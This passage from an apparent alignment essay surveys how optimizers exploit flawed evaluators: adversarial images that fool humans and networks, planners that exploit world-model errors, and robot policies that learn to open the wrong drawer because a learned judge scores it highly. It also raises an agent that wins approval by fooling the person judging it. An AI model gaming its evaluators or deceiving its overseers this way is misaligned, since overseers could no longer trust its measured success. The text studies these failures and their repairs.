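- **An agent that values diamonds would still test the limits of the concept.** It might find a cheaper process that adds impurities, and then have to decide how impure a diamond can be.

Turner replies that values needn't be exact, and that an agent that cares about diamonds tries to avoid errors in its own judgment, while one that cares about evaluations seeks them out. That seems right for an agent with roughly the intended values, and it is a good reason not to make the score itself the goal. But an agent that has learned to want pictures of diamonds wouldn't regard its pictures as an error, so the designers would still need robust evaluation during training to check what it had learned.

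### How easily altered images mislead people

People also act as evaluators, and they take in a lot of visual detail. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, changing pixel values by up to 32 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They showed the altered photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Of the 35 people who had to tell cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the altered photographs than on the originals.

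To check that noise alone wasn't the cause, they also added each alteration upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but no longer fools the networks. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse with the upright alteration than with the flipped one. With no time limit, the altered pictures generally didn't fool people.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for weaker effects without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. The alterations changed pixel values by 2 to 16 steps. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, they shifted choices by about 3 to 7 percentage points in the direction the networks predicted. The experiment could detect this slight bias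 only because both pictures showed the same object.

Human agreement with networks can also be an artifact of the test. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers controlled for the choice of images and answer options, and agreement fell to near chance. They suggest that people in earlier tests made educated guesses from superficial features such as color.

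*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger effect from changes designed with robust networks. Each image had 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 30. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Neither random changes of the same length nor changes designed with an ordinary network had such an effect.

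A change of length 30 typically shifts each number by about 20 brightness steps. The panda photograph changed by about one step per number, which is a length of about 1.5 for an image of this size. People and networks look at the same 150,528 numbers, so high dimension alone can't explain why the ordinary network is so much more fragile.

However, these comparisons may overstate human robustness. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgment, so researchers have to attack people with images designed for networks. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time might be vulnerable to attacks that researchers would not find using any network.

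The people in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues may also not have been wrong. The effect was about the same for viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds, and if most people see a frog in a picture, perhaps it is now a picture of a frog. Davis finds the result encouraging because changing the robust network's answer also changed what people saw. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that ordinary training methods would always leave strange errors for a powerful intelligence to find. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. Davis sees the new result as some evidence for Christiano's view, at least for images.

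### Optimizing a friend's values

In his comments under *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Mindermann also imagined an agent that optimizes his friend's values instead of his own. His intuition was that this would be much less bad than optimizing a typical flawed proxy, because he and his friend have learned similar high-level features, such as what counts as happiness, and differ only in how much importance they give them.

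Suppose you and a friend both score situations by adding up the same features, none of which can be negative, and your friend gives each feature between half and twice the weight you do. Your friend's total for any situation is then between half and twice yours. Your friend scores their own favorite situation at least as high as yours, so they give it at least half of your maximum score. You must therefore give it at least a quarter of your maximum, however many features there are.

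The guarantee fails if your friend gives some feature no weight at all, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. It also requires the agent to measure the features correctly. An agent that maximizes a neural network's estimate of happiness could weight the features exactly as you do and still fill the world with something the network wrongly scores as happiness. Mindermann therefore speculated that much of the alignment problem might consist of learning robust features like those people use.

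Turner's distinction matters here too, between an agent that pursues what your friend values and one that pursues your friend's approval of its plans. The second agent could get that approval by fooling your friend.

### Planners that exploit a world model

Robots and simulated agents already use learned models to search for plans. A world model predicts what an agent's actions will lead to, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. Tian and colleagues tested a common planner, the cross-entropy method. It tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predictions, draws 300 new ones near those, and repeats this 30 times.

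In the Wall task, the agent has to move through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcome kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six.

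Tian and colleagues couldn't reliably detect the bad plans from the world model's predictions, which looked as realistic as those for good plans. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. A consistency check worked better. A small separate network estimates the total movement that would connect the predicted situations, and the planner penalizes any plan whose actions don't add up to that movement. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

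High dimension is a poor explanation for the failures on Wall. A plan has 25 actions, and if each is a movement in two dimensions, the search controls only 50 numbers. Tian and colleagues traced the errors to training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the pictures. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success to 82%, slightly more than the consistency check achieved.

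Planners that follow the gradient have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that these planners push the world model into situations it rarely or never saw in training, where small prediction errors build up from step to step. The paper's method corrects the planner's predicted trajectories and retrains the model on them. This resembles collecting fresh labels for a reward model, but has the advantage that running the actions shows what really happens, so nobody has to judge the predictions.

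*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) restricts the search instead. Its planner adjusts both the actions and the situations in between, and it exploited the model's response to tiny changes in those situations. To prevent this, the planner ignores the model's gradient with respect to the situations and uses only the gradient with respect to the actions. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that an attack gets weaker when it can use fewer dimensions, although the size of the effect will depend on the model.

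### Models that judge robots and computer agents

A world model predicts what will happen, but someone or something still has to judge whether the result is what the user wanted. Developers increasingly give this job to models that compare images with an instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) reports mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, which scored a failed attempt to pull out a drawer 5 out of 5 and a successful one 2 out of 5.

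Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied what such mistakes do to training. They trained simulated robots to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos. At the start, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. These are the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Training signal | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
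| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Robometer also looked accurate in an ordinary test, scoring a success above a failure about 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot hardly achieved anything. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

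The explanation is the same reweighting that a KL penalty produces in language models. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing almost nothing, so it became more common even though it didn't outscore success. The robot was already opening the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, so it didn't have to discover an unusual situation. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would cause trouble in a stacking task. In the arrangement they picked, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, with no such rise in the other two.

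The last row of the table shows their repair. They rendered each video again with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then scored the new version with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and someone who knows which objects shouldn't count. On a real robot, policies trained with the original Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained with the repaired scores.

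Judges that read a log of an agent's actions make similar mistakes. *ARE* (2025) tested a language model as a judge of 450 attempts at computer tasks that people had already marked as successes or failures. Only 53% of the attempts the model accepted were real successes. A structured checker built on the same model, with tests for each required action and its timing, raised this to 99%. Both judges had the same actions and criteria, so the improvement came from how the checker organized the judgment.
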